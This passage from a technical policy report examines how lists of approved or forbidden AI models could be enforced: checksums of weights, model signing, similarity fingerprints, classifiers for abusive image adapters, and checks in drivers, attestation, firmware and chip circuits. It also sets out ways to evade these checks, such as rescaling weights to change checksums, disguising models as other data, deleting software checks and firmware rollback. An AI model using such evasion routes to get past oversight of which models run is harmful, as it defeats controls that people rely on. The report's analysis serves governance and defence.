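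Automatic admission to the allowlist would remove most of the waiting. Developers would register once, and machines would accept any model that a registered developer had signed, much as administrators trust a software publisher. The maintainer would review developers instead of individual models. However, a registered developer can make a mistake, lose control of its signing key, or sign other people's models for money. The maintainer can cancel the registration afterwards, but cancellation works like a denylist and has the same delay. Registration also favours established companies over anonymous hobbyists, who make many of the harmless derivatives.

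Researchers need an exemption because they have to test unapproved models, including dangerous ones, and resume unfinished training. People who wanted to run a refused model would then have a strong reason to pose as researchers or steal an exempt machine's credentials. One way to limit the damage would be to adapt Offline Licensing, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes. Each licence unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the operator gets another. An exemption with such a budget would let a laboratory test an unapproved model but not run a large service. However, research that involves training would need a budget large enough to also allow a good deal of misuse.

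The last design uses a denylist in normal times and switches to an allowlist when somebody declares an emergency. It resembles the 2025 forum proposal to move from blacklists to whitelists once there were too many bad models, except that the change could be sudden and temporary. Models would not need approval in normal times, and in an emergency the maintainer could block a fast-spreading family of altered models without finding every copy.

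The allowlist would have to exist before the emergency, because a maintainer that began approving models only once it had started would shut down nearly everything. The list could start with every model published before a certain date, minus those under suspicion. That would keep familiar services running but leave out most private models, whose checksums the maintainer would never have seen. The switch would also put a mechanism for refusing all unapproved models on every participating machine. Somebody would have to decide what counted as an emergency and when it was over.

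A mechanism that people rarely use is also likely to fail when they need it. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend that administrators first run a program allowlist in audit mode, which logs the programs that run without blocking any. Machines could run the emergency list the same way and report which models it would have blocked. The maintainer would learn in advance which hospitals and companies the switch would cut off, but only by collecting records of what they run.

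## Identifying a model and its modified copies

Under either kind of list, a machine has to identify the model it is about to run. One checksum is enough if the model is a single unaltered file. But large models come as many files, and people alter the popular ones every day, so the list's maintainer has to decide what counts as the same model.

### What to hash

A downloaded model is a folder containing the model's weights, which may fill one file or a few hundred. The folder also holds a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbers for the model) and some documentation.

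The simplest method is to list the checksum of every weight file and have the enforcement point refuse any file that matches. The maintainer should leave out small files, because related models often share them. If the list included the tokenizer of one dangerous Qwen derivative, machines might refuse thousands of harmless models that use the same tokenizer. Listing files individually also fills the list quickly. If each model came in 200 weight files, a million entries would cover only 5,000 models. Splitting the same weights at different points also produces files with new checksums.

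A manifest lists every file in a model's folder with its checksum, and the manifest's own checksum then identifies the whole collection. Any change to the files shows up, which helps a user who wants to know that a model arrived intact. IBM, which signs its Granite models as an experiment, tells users to make sure that they have not added, removed or modified any file before they verify the signature. This sensitivity makes manifest checksums a poor fit for a denylist, because somebody can change the checksum by adding a page of notes to the folder while leaving the weights exactly the same.

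Hashing the tensors (the arrays of weights) instead of the files avoids both problems. For each tensor i, the program computes

h_i = H(name, shape, number format, values),

where H is the hash function. It then puts the results in a standard order, such as alphabetical order of name, and hashes them together:

h = H(h_1, h_2, …, h_n).

Packing 200 files into one leaves h unchanged. So does converting the weights to another file format, as long as the new format stores the same numbers and the program can translate that format's tensor names and layouts back into the standard ones. Storing the numbers at lower precision still changes h.

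In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a system that works along these lines, although they aim to catch tampering. It computes the checksum from the model's tensors once they are in the GPU's memory, either for the whole model or for each layer. Checksums for each layer could help a maintainer, because people sometimes retrain a few layers and freeze the rest. The frozen layers keep their checksums, so an enforcement point could recognise a partly retrained copy by exact matching. But if the listed model is itself a partly retrained version of a harmless one, the two share their frozen layers, and the maintainer would have to list only the layers that differ from the harmless model's.

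Adapters need their own entries because a user can add one at load time without changing the base model's checksum. An enforcement point that hashed only the base model would let the combination through. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical size of 25 megabytes for an adapter to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model of about 5 gigabytes.

### Hashing a terabyte

Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so a second processor can't shorten the 500 seconds it takes to hash a one-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second.

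Tree hashing removes the dependence between steps. In the usual version, a Merkle tree, the program divides the data into blocks and hashes each one independently. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one value remains, the checksum. Sixteen streams at 2 gigabytes a second each would hash a terabyte in about 31 seconds, if the storage can deliver 32 gigabytes a second. Combining the results adds very little time. A terabyte cut into one-megabyte blocks gives a million blocks and a tree about 20 levels high. If one block changes, the program has to redo only the hashes on the path from that block to the top.

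The assumed 2 gigabytes a second may be generous for an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. At four bytes a weight, that is about 0.25 gigabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte would take more than an hour. Their GPU version ran up to 269 times faster than the baseline on an ordinary processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that if a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the GPU can hash it in chunks. It also suggests that layers shared by several models be verified only once.

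The checksum from a tree depends on the block size and the rule for combining the blocks, so two programs with different settings compute different values for the same model. A shared list would have to prescribe one method.

The chance that an unrelated file matches one of a million SHA-256 entries is 10^6 / 2^256, or about 10^-71. If a list of exact checksums blocked the wrong model, the likely cause would be a clerical error, such as somebody listing the wrong file.

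### Model signing in practice

Working software for manifests already exists. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). An OMS signature file lists every file in the model with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's own files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, which the project developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that publishers can use a self-issued certificate, one from a recognised authority, or Sigstore's public service.

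NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, which uses a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example. A maintainer could copy the checksums of the weight files from a signed model's manifest and list the model without downloading it.

A signature of this kind lets users check a model's origin and integrity. CoSAI (2025), an industry coalition that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, treats it as the first of three levels of model signing. At the next level, publishers link a model's signature to those of the models it came from. The operator of an allowlist could require a signed chain back to an approved model. Such chains would add little to a denylist, because nobody who retrains a forbidden model has to sign a record of where it came from.

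The most advanced level adds signed claims about a model, which software can check against a policy. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) outline a gate that would allow, quarantine or block a model based on these claims. They tie each claim to the checksum of the exact file, so a retrained copy could not inherit the original model's test results. They also warn that integrity checks cannot rule out bad behaviour such as a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger). The paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet.

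### Derivatives and the limits of exact matching

Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) changes a model's weights. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, merging combines the weights of two or more models, and format conversion rewrites the files for another program. Most people do these things only to get a model that fits on a laptop or does a particular job better, but each operation produces files with new checksums. An exact denylist therefore covers only unaltered copies and any altered ones that the maintainer finds and lists individually. Hashing tensors extends this to repackaged copies, but not to copies whose weights have changed.

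Popular families acquire derivatives faster than anyone could list them by hand. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted about 151,000 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, Fortune reports, so each has about 330 derivatives on average. Qwen gains about 200 derivatives a day, so a maintainer who wanted to cover the whole family would have to add about 1,400 entries a week.

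These counts depend on how a derivative is defined. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count a model as a derivative if its uploader names the parent in a tag on Hugging Face and people have downloaded it more than five times. They leave out re-uploads in formats for local use because these would inflate a measure of influence. A denylist has to deal with those copies too, since they run just as well. An uploader can also omit the tag to hide a model's origin. It is also hard to predict which model families will need attention. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

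*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. An entry for the original alone would have covered one model in 147. Of the original's 18 direct derivatives, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had descendants. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then fast, then levelled off. A maintainer who lists a model during the slow phase therefore has far fewer copies to find than one who waits for evidence of harm.

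Counting models can overstate the problem, because many derivatives have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the base. The rest went to originals and first-round derivatives, which are easier to find.

Some first-round copies are also predictable. According to Hugging Face's *Release Report* (2026), official quantised versions of Tencent's Hy3 appeared within eleven days of the model, and a converted version of another model had 1.79 million downloads in 30 days. A maintainer could list official versions as they come out. It could also run the popular conversion tools itself and, if a tool always produces the same output from the same settings, list that output before anybody uploads it. Fine-tuned copies can't be predicted this way because the data and random choices differ between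 runs.

### How similarity fingerprints work

A similarity fingerprint is meant to stay recognisable after a model changes. A program computes fingerprints of the listed model and the suspect model, scores their similarity, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold matches more derivatives but also more unrelated models. The methods differ mainly in what they compare, which determines how much access to the suspect model they need.

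Some compare weights. The most direct way is to treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers, a and b, and compute the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Light fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the score stays near 1. However, *FNF* (2026) notes that it is possible to rewrite a model's weights in ways that leave its output unchanged but defeat a direct comparison. Newer methods therefore use quantities that such rewriting does not affect. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes the spectrum (a set of values that summarise a matrix) of particular weight matrices. A program can compute this from the file without running the model.

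Other methods compare internal representations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes feeding the same inputs to both models and comparing these numbers. One common measure, CKA, tests whether the two sets of numbers have the same geometry. Comparing representations usually requires the weights and enough hardware to run the model.

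The remaining methods need only a model's outputs, so they can work on a model behind a web service. Exact wording is unreliable for identifying a model because it changes with the prompt, the settings and any retraining. *Stemma* (2026) instead sorts outputs into a limited set of decisions and tests whether a suspect model has inherited the source model's pattern of decisions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that language models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. Developers shuffle their training data, so if a suspect has memorized the later examples in one developer's training order better than the earlier ones, coincidence is unlikely. This gives a statistical test with a false-alarm rate that the tester can set, but the developer has to record the order and share it with the tester.

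### What recent tests found

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested fingerprints on fine-tuned, pruned (cut down by removing weights), quantised and merged models. Two weight-based scores fell clearly on some of the fine-tuned models, while the score from the paper's own method stayed close to 1 on all of them. So a weight comparison is likely to work on a lightly modified copy but may fail on a heavily retrained one.

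*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) derives its fingerprint from a model's internal representations associated with refusing requests. The method ranked the correct family first for all 76 derivatives tested, which came from six families, though the margins were narrowest for merged models. Because this test always picks the most similar of the six families, it can't show how often a model from outside them would be falsely matched. The paper addresses that question with eight independently trained models, whose pairwise similarity averaged less than 0.01. This result is encouraging, but it covers only 28 pairs.

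*AttnDiff* (2026) tests both kinds of error together, on 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.25 it caught all 36 derivatives, and 82 per cent of its matches were correct. This implies 44 matches in total, so it wrongly matched eight of the unrelated models, or about a quarter. A higher threshold should reduce the number of false matches, but it would probably also miss some derivatives.

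*FNF* found errors of both kinds in CKA. CKA gave high similarity scores to clearly unrelated models, and it missed the common origin of Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B, whose developers started from Mistral's weights and increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. *FNF* proposes a rival method, which is a conflict of interest. Most of these papers have the same conflict, and they tend to find that their own method beats the others on models they selected.

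A formal guarantee can help, but it may cover only one kind of error. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes a suspect model and a list of possible ancestors, and returns a set that contains all the true ancestors with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 5 per cent, the method would miss a true ancestor at most one time in 20. The guarantee does not limit how many unrelated models are in the set, although the method is designed to keep the set small.

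The tests are also too small to establish the low false-match rates that a large screening programme would need. If a test finds no false matches among n unrelated models, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent therefore requires testing about 3,000 unrelated models and finding no false matches. The spectral fingerprinting paper compares methods on 29 pairs of models and says that the risk of false matches in large registries needs further study.

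### Why descent is not danger

A correct match shows only that one model came from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* defines a derived model as one made from another through fine-tuning, quantisation or other light changes, regardless of what it can do. A derivative may have lost the ability that got its ancestor listed, and an independently trained model may be just as dangerous without matching anything.

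The more serious problem arises when the listed model is itself a fine-tuned version of a harmless one. A good fingerprint doesn't change much with fine-tuning, but here fine-tuning made the model dangerous, so the fingerprint will also match the harmless parent and its other derivatives. If somebody trained a Qwen model to help with cyberattacks and the maintainer listed its fingerprint, machines that rejected every match could block much of the Qwen family.

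To avoid this, the maintainer would need to distinguish the listed model from its close relatives, which is a different task from recognising its family. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) tested this using model outputs. Its classifier easily told some pairs of related models apart, but on others it did only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

If the parent's weights are public, the maintainer could subtract them from the weights of the listed model and the suspect, then compare the differences. Two models fine-tuned separately from the same parent should show different changes, while a copy of the listed model should show much the same changes as the listed model. A match would be evidence that the suspect shares the listed model's fine-tuning, but someone would still have to check what the suspect can do.

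### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

An adapter file contains only the changes to a base model, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights to find them. Researchers have used this to study whether they can tell what an adapter is for without a known model to match it against. Most of this work concerns image models and child sexual abuse material, where testing an adapter by generating images would be illegal in many countries.

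Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a method called Gaussian probing at MIT, Boston University and Thorn. An image model of this type starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. The researchers add the adapter to its base model, feed in random noise without any prompt and record the activity in selected layers. They never turn the result into an image. With m samples of noise and T steps, the fingerprint of an adapter Δ is in the simplest case the average

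Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j),

where ν_j is the j-th noise sample and H_t is the activity at step t. A simple classifier then learns to separate the fingerprints of harmful adapters from those of harmless ones.

The researchers compared about 1,000 ordinary and adult-content adapters from Civitai with adapters made for abuse imagery, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The method identified all 126 abuse adapters, of which 18 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It also wrongly flagged some safe adapters, fewer than 1 per cent on the two Stable Diffusion models but 4.21 per cent on FLUX. On FLUX it also flagged 1.90 per cent of the adult-content adapters, and the researchers suspect that some of these may be abusive.

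*New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, MIT's account of the work by Zewe, describes the method as 100 per cent accurate in identifying the abusive models. This is correct as a detection rate but leaves out false flags. On FLUX, the method would flag about 4,200 of every 100,000 safe adapters. The perfect detection rate is also uncertain because the samples were small. The method caught all 18 abusive adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than about one in six there. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the groups are separable under the study's conditions, not that detection would be near-perfect in deployment.

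Their earlier experiments show why a classifier needs to learn the right signal. On adapters from Civitai, a classifier that used the raw weights at first performed about as well as Gaussian probing. But it had partly learned incidental traces of how people train adult-content adapters. When the researchers removed those traces, its AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

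At the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, found a way to read an adapter's subject without running a model at all. A LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding a small update, ΔW. In the idealised case the update is

ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a is the cue that the adapter responds to, w is the direction that it adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, recovers w from ΔW. The researchers do this for each relevant layer, join the results and train a classifier on them. Since w does not depend on γ, the method still works if somebody changes the adapter's strength.

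The researchers trained 957 harmless adapters on subjects such as birds, landscapes and faces, and a classifier identified the subject with an AUROC of 0.976. On faces alone, it distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. Age was the nearest lawful substitute for the real target. The age classifier made no confident errors on 627 adapters unrelated to age, but by the 3/n rule, its true rate of confident errors on such adapters could still be nearly 0.5 per cent.

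Africa and colleagues also compared their method with Gaussian probing. Their method did better on age (AUROC 0.993 against 0.967), while probing did slightly better across all seven categories of subject (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the two gave 0.993 to 0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses. When the researchers hid an adapter's age-related training behind a secret trigger word, their method's AUROC fell to 0.83, although it stayed at 0.96 for children. They did not test any abusive adapters. The classifier must also be trained separately for each base model. The researchers withheld details of two moderately effective evasion techniques.

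Neither method carries over easily to general-purpose models. An image adapter usually has one subject, whereas a language model that helps with cyberattacks also does many other things. Yuan and colleagues can check an image model for a chosen celebrity or cartoon character with over 90 per cent accuracy, but only if they have example pictures. For language models, *W2T* (2026) predicts from an adapter's weights how well it will do on a set of science questions. This is closer to measuring capability, but the adapters were all trained on that one task. Nobody seems to have shown that anyone can tell from weights alone whether an unfamiliar language model is dangerous.

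### False matches at scale

Even a very good fingerprint produces mostly false matches when real derivatives are rare. Suppose that a maintainer screens two million models, roughly the number Hugging Face (2026) reported hosting in 2025, and that 200 of them descend from a listed model. If the fingerprint matches 90 per cent of those 200 and 0.1 per cent of the unrelated models, it produces 180 correct matches and about 2,000 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of its matches are then correct.

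The share depends heavily on the false-match rate. The first two rows below use error rates from the tests of *AttnDiff* and Gaussian probing, and the third uses the upper limit for the age classifier. These tests measured different things on small samples, so the rows are only a rough guide to how far current results are from what large-scale screening would need.

| False-match rate | False matches in two million | Share of matches that are right |
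|---|---|---|
| 24% | 485,000 | 0.04% |
| 4.2% | 84,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 90% |

The table gives the rate for the whole list, not for one comparison. If the list held 1,000 fingerprints and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of matching a given harmless model, about 63 per cent of harmless models would match at least one. In practice, errors would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a longer list still needs a stricter threshold.

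A second test, run on the models the first one matched, could remove many of the errors. If it caught 90 per cent of the derivatives among them and wrongly matched 1 per cent of the other models, 162 real matches and 20 false ones would be left, so 89 per cent of the matches would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both tend to misclassify the same kinds of model.

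At a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, people could check the matches, although the matches would be too unreliable for automatic blocking. Checking 2,180 matches for half an hour each would take one person about six months. After that, 3,000 new models a day would produce about three false matches daily. The reviewer would have to establish that the suspect model is a derivative and that it is still dangerous, and half an hour may be enough only for the first. The maintainer could then add the exact checksum of each confirmed copy to the denylist, so enforcement points would not need to use similarity scores. This would work only for copies that the maintainer can find and examine, and the maintainer would have to search again each time a copy was changed.

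## Where the check runs

There are six main places to compare models with a checksum list, from websites that already do it to chips that nobody has built. Broadly, the easier an enforcement point is to set up, the easier it is for users to avoid. (Inference software, in the second row, is any program that runs a trained model.)

| Enforcement point | Who controls it | What it can check | Whom it reaches | How soon | How users can avoid it |
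|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | The site's operator | Complete files | People who get models there | In use now | Get the file elsewhere |
| Inference software | Its developers, often volunteers | Complete files at load | Users of that program | Months | Delete the check or change program |
| Cloud provider | The provider | Files on managed services; mostly billing and hardware data on rented servers | Its customers | Now, on managed services | Change provider or buy hardware |
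| Operating system or GPU driver | Microsoft, Apple, Linux developers; Nvidia and its rivals | Files (operating system) or blocks of numbers (driver) | Anyone who installs the update | A year or two | Keep an old version or alter the code |
| Chip firmware | The chip's manufacturer | Data and operations on the chip | Owners of chips that take the update | 2–5 years | Refuse the update or break the protection |
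| New chip hardware | The chip's designer | The same, with more protection against tampering | Buyers of new chips | 5½–8 years to wide use | Use other chips or attack the circuits |

The times for firmware and new hardware come from estimates discussed below. The others are rough judgements.

### Websites, programs and cloud services

Checking is easiest for hosting sites because complete files pass through their servers. Civitai already checks both uploads and stored models. But a site cannot control a file after someone downloads it, and that person can keep it or share it through another site.

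A check in inference software runs on the user's machine, so it covers copies of a model from any source. Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, already stores model files under names based on their SHA-256 checksums, which a check could compare with the list. But most of these programs are open source, so users can delete the check, as they could with Invoke's. The check would still help a company stop its own staff from loading listed models by mistake.

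Cloud providers have more power because they own the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to control AI through hardware and rates refusal by cloud providers as deployable now. Providers can already suspend accounts, limit access to AI chips or decline to deploy a model.

It is hard to find out which model a customer is running. On a managed service, the provider loads the file itself and can hash it. On a rented server, the customer loads the file, and the provider normally has only billing and hardware data, such as chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers using such data have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work. They also detect training rather than identify the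 particular model, and two models with the same architecture but different weights use practically the same power and bandwidth.

To enforce a list on rented servers, a provider would have to inspect customers' disks or make every customer install a checking program. Customers with medical or financial data would object. Cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which is meant to hide a customer's data even from the provider. A customer who is refused service can go to a provider in another country or buy a server.

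### Operating systems and GPU drivers

Operating systems already let antivirus programs examine a file before another program opens it, so Microsoft or Apple could add a check for listed models fairly quickly. The check would reach many people who never change their settings. But most AI servers run Linux, whose source code anyone can alter, and the people who run large models on these servers are among those best able to remove a check.

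A GPU driver is harder to replace because the chip's manufacturer usually writes it. For this reason, the 2026 LessWrong proposal for certificates would put the check in Nvidia's CUDA software. However, Nvidia's experience with a similar restriction is discouraging. In 2021 it sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected one kind of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed. Nvidia said the driver, the firmware and the chip authenticated one another to stop people from removing the limit. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test driver without the limit. By 2022 mining software could bypass the limit completely, even though Nvidia had a commercial reason to make it work and had to recognise only one well-known computation.

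Data centres also use management software that monitors whole clusters of GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses using it to limit cluster size, but expresses doubt that governments could mandate this without leaving operators cheap ways to tamper with it. Data centres also buy equipment from different suppliers, whose management tools differ. A model check run through this software would face both problems.

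### From a file to numbers in memory

Checksums are hard to check in a driver or chip because the model is no longer a file when it gets there. While loading the model, the inference program may convert the weights to another number format, rearrange them for speed and divide them among several GPUs. It then copies them into GPU memory in blocks and sends a stream of operations, such as an instruction to multiply the block at one address by the block at another. The stream doesn't have to include the model's name or mark which blocks are weights and which are the user's text. If an operator spreads the same model over eight GPUs instead of four, each GPU receives different blocks, and no block has the checksum of the original file.

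The inference program could tell the driver which file it had loaded, but a dishonest program could report an approved model's checksum and load another model. A trusted component could instead hash the weights once they are in GPU memory, as Gan and Ghodsi's system does. This works when the operator wants to detect tampering, but not when the operator wants to hide a listed model. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The operator can store 2W in memory and halve the result, because

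½(2W)x = Wx.

Doubling a number in the usual binary formats is exact unless the number is extremely large, so the model's output stays the same. But nearly every stored number has changed, which changes the checksum, so a denylist enforced in GPU memory would miss this copy.

An allowlist would block 2W because nobody had approved those numbers. But GPUs also run video games and weather simulations, which load large blocks of numbers that no model maintainer has approved. If the chip let such programs through, an operator could load a model disguised as weather data. Otherwise, every program that used a GPU would need approval.

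One solution Scher and Thiergart describe is to approve the code as well as the weights. An international authority would certify a task, such as running a particular Llama model on a particular Nvidia server, and issue the exact GPU code for it. Chips would run only approved code. They rate this as medium feasibility, in two to five years. They rate the opposite approach, in which chips run everything except certain operations needed for training, as low feasibility, in 2 to 15 years. They write that it may be impossible because the forbidden operations are mathematically similar to permitted ones.

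### How attestation could supply the link

Trusted execution and attestation could together connect the file to the weights in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose contents other software, including the operating system, cannot read or change. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about what it has loaded.

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
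2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and records the firmware's hash, F.
3. A small trusted program, the loader, copies the model's file into protected memory and computes its checksum, h, from the bytes it copies. Because it reads each byte only once, nobody can swap the file between the check and the load.
4. The chip signs a report containing F, the hash C of the loader and the inference code, the checksum h, and a random number n that the verifier has just sent: Sign(F, C, h, n).
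5. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure that it trusts F and C, and looks h up in the list. Since n is new, the operator can't reuse an old report.

Nothing has blocked the model by this stage, so either the loader has to block listed models or the verifier has to withhold something the machine needs, such as a licence or a decryption key.

Parts of such a check already exist. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU has keys built in at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware and can produce attestation reports. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a trusted execution environment hash a model's weights and inference code, so that inspectors can confirm that a deployed model is the one they evaluated. In 2024 they called the technology very close to ready for use and estimated that it would take one to four years. A developer would have a strong incentive to load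 the approved model during the inspection, so it is harder to show that the same model runs afterwards.

Even a perfect report shows only that one chip loaded one model at one time. An operator could attest an approved model on one GPU and run a forbidden one on another. To rule this out, every chip would have to refuse unapproved code, or the operator would have to account for all its chips' working time. The report also identifies the code without showing that it is correct, so the verifier would need to examine the inference code in case it adds an adapter after the model has loaded.

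The hardware may also be weaker than the cryptography. Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's version of a TEE, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Makers of confidential-computing systems generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, because they assume that a cloud company guards the machines for its customers. That assumption may not hold for a model list, since the machine's owner may be the attacker.

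Ansari also says that confidential computing on GPUs works on only one GPU at a time, which is too small for the largest models. That limit is probably easing, since Nvidia advertises protected links between GPUs in Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

Rival governments may not trust the chips at all. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that they are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, and even less likely to trust them to withstand the vendors' own government. Cankaya would instead put simple recording devices on the network cables of existing data centres. The devices would send signed hashes of the traffic to the other government, while the operator kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could then pick random samples for the operator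 to submit to an isolated facility, which would rerun the work to check that it came from an approved model.

This system detects violations and does not prevent them, but sampling can be a strong deterrent. If inspectors test one task in 1,000 and an operator runs 5,000 forbidden tasks, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

The chance of detecting a single forbidden task is only 0.1 per cent. The system therefore suits treaties that aim to catch sustained cheating, but it offers little protection against a model that could do its damage in one short run. It also requires guards, cameras and inspections, so it could not cover a server in somebody's office.

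### Firmware and workload approval

Manufacturers can change a chip's firmware after selling it, so they could add a firmware check to some existing GPUs. Scher and Thiergart consider two versions. In the first, workload approval, a verifier approves each task in advance and the chip works only if it receives a valid signature. A model list could work this way if the verifier signed approved pairs of weights and code, h and C. The second version is a firmware update that limits chips to approved functions. Their examples are a ban on training across more than 16 GPUs and a rule that chips may train only models approved by an international authority. A rule about which finished models a chip may run would go beyond these examples.

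They rate both versions as medium feasibility, in two to five years, and say that choosing an allowlist or a denylist probably affects how feasible the firmware restriction is. They don't say which is easier, but the 2W example suggests the allowlist is. A chip can require a valid signature without analysing the model, whereas to enforce a denylist it must identify a forbidden model however it has been disguised.

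These ratings are closer to a best case than a forecast. "Medium" means that the technical innovation would probably take fewer than 200 experts about a year. The time estimates also assume political will comparable to the American response to 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. They add that a verifier may need extensive access to a developer's algorithms to approve workloads, and that both restrictions could be very hard to secure on existing chips.

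Firmware also needs protection against rollback, or owners could reinstall the version without the check. The H100 appears to have such protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure enough. Owners could also refuse to install the update. Expiring licences would give them a reason to keep the firmware current, because the chip would stop working without a new licence. But the chip would first need firmware that requires licences, and owners of unrestricted chips have little reason to install it.

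Firmware that only counts computation, as in Offline Licensing, is easier to introduce, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate its resistance to tampering as low. One of the paper's authors is from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

Their paper also covers model locking, which would act earlier than a list. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model elsewhere until an oversight body released the key. The developer could still misuse the model internally, but could not publish usable weights without permission. This would avoid the need to find altered copies, at least for models trained on such chips. It would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and it needs hardware changes that Al Ramiah and colleagues expect to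 take one to five years.

### Off-switches built into the chip

The most secure designs build the restriction into the chip's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of small "security blocks" to each AI chip. Each block controls something that ordinary computation needs, such as a switch that routes data left or right. The block also keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence increases the allowance, and every operation reduces it by one. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip from working.

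To get a licence, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence containing that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. An old licence won't work because it contains a different number. The chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract.

The main defence is the large number of blocks. An attacker who disables one block gains almost nothing, because errors from the others would still ruin the computation. Disabling most of them would take thousands of precise edits to circuits right beside the logic the attacker wants to keep. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

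Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight budget once designers add protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. The extra area may be acceptable, since blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 per cent of an H100. Design effort and mistakes may be bigger problems than area, because a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work on every chip of that type.

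The design controls how much a chip computes, regardless of which model it runs. Petrie mentions licences that permit only specific model weights as future work, but does not describe how they would work. They would also face the file-to-memory problem, because a block that routes data left or right cannot identify which model the data belongs to. Some other component would have to hash the weights and signal the blocks. An attacker could then target that component instead of the thousands of blocks, unless the designers could duplicate it too.

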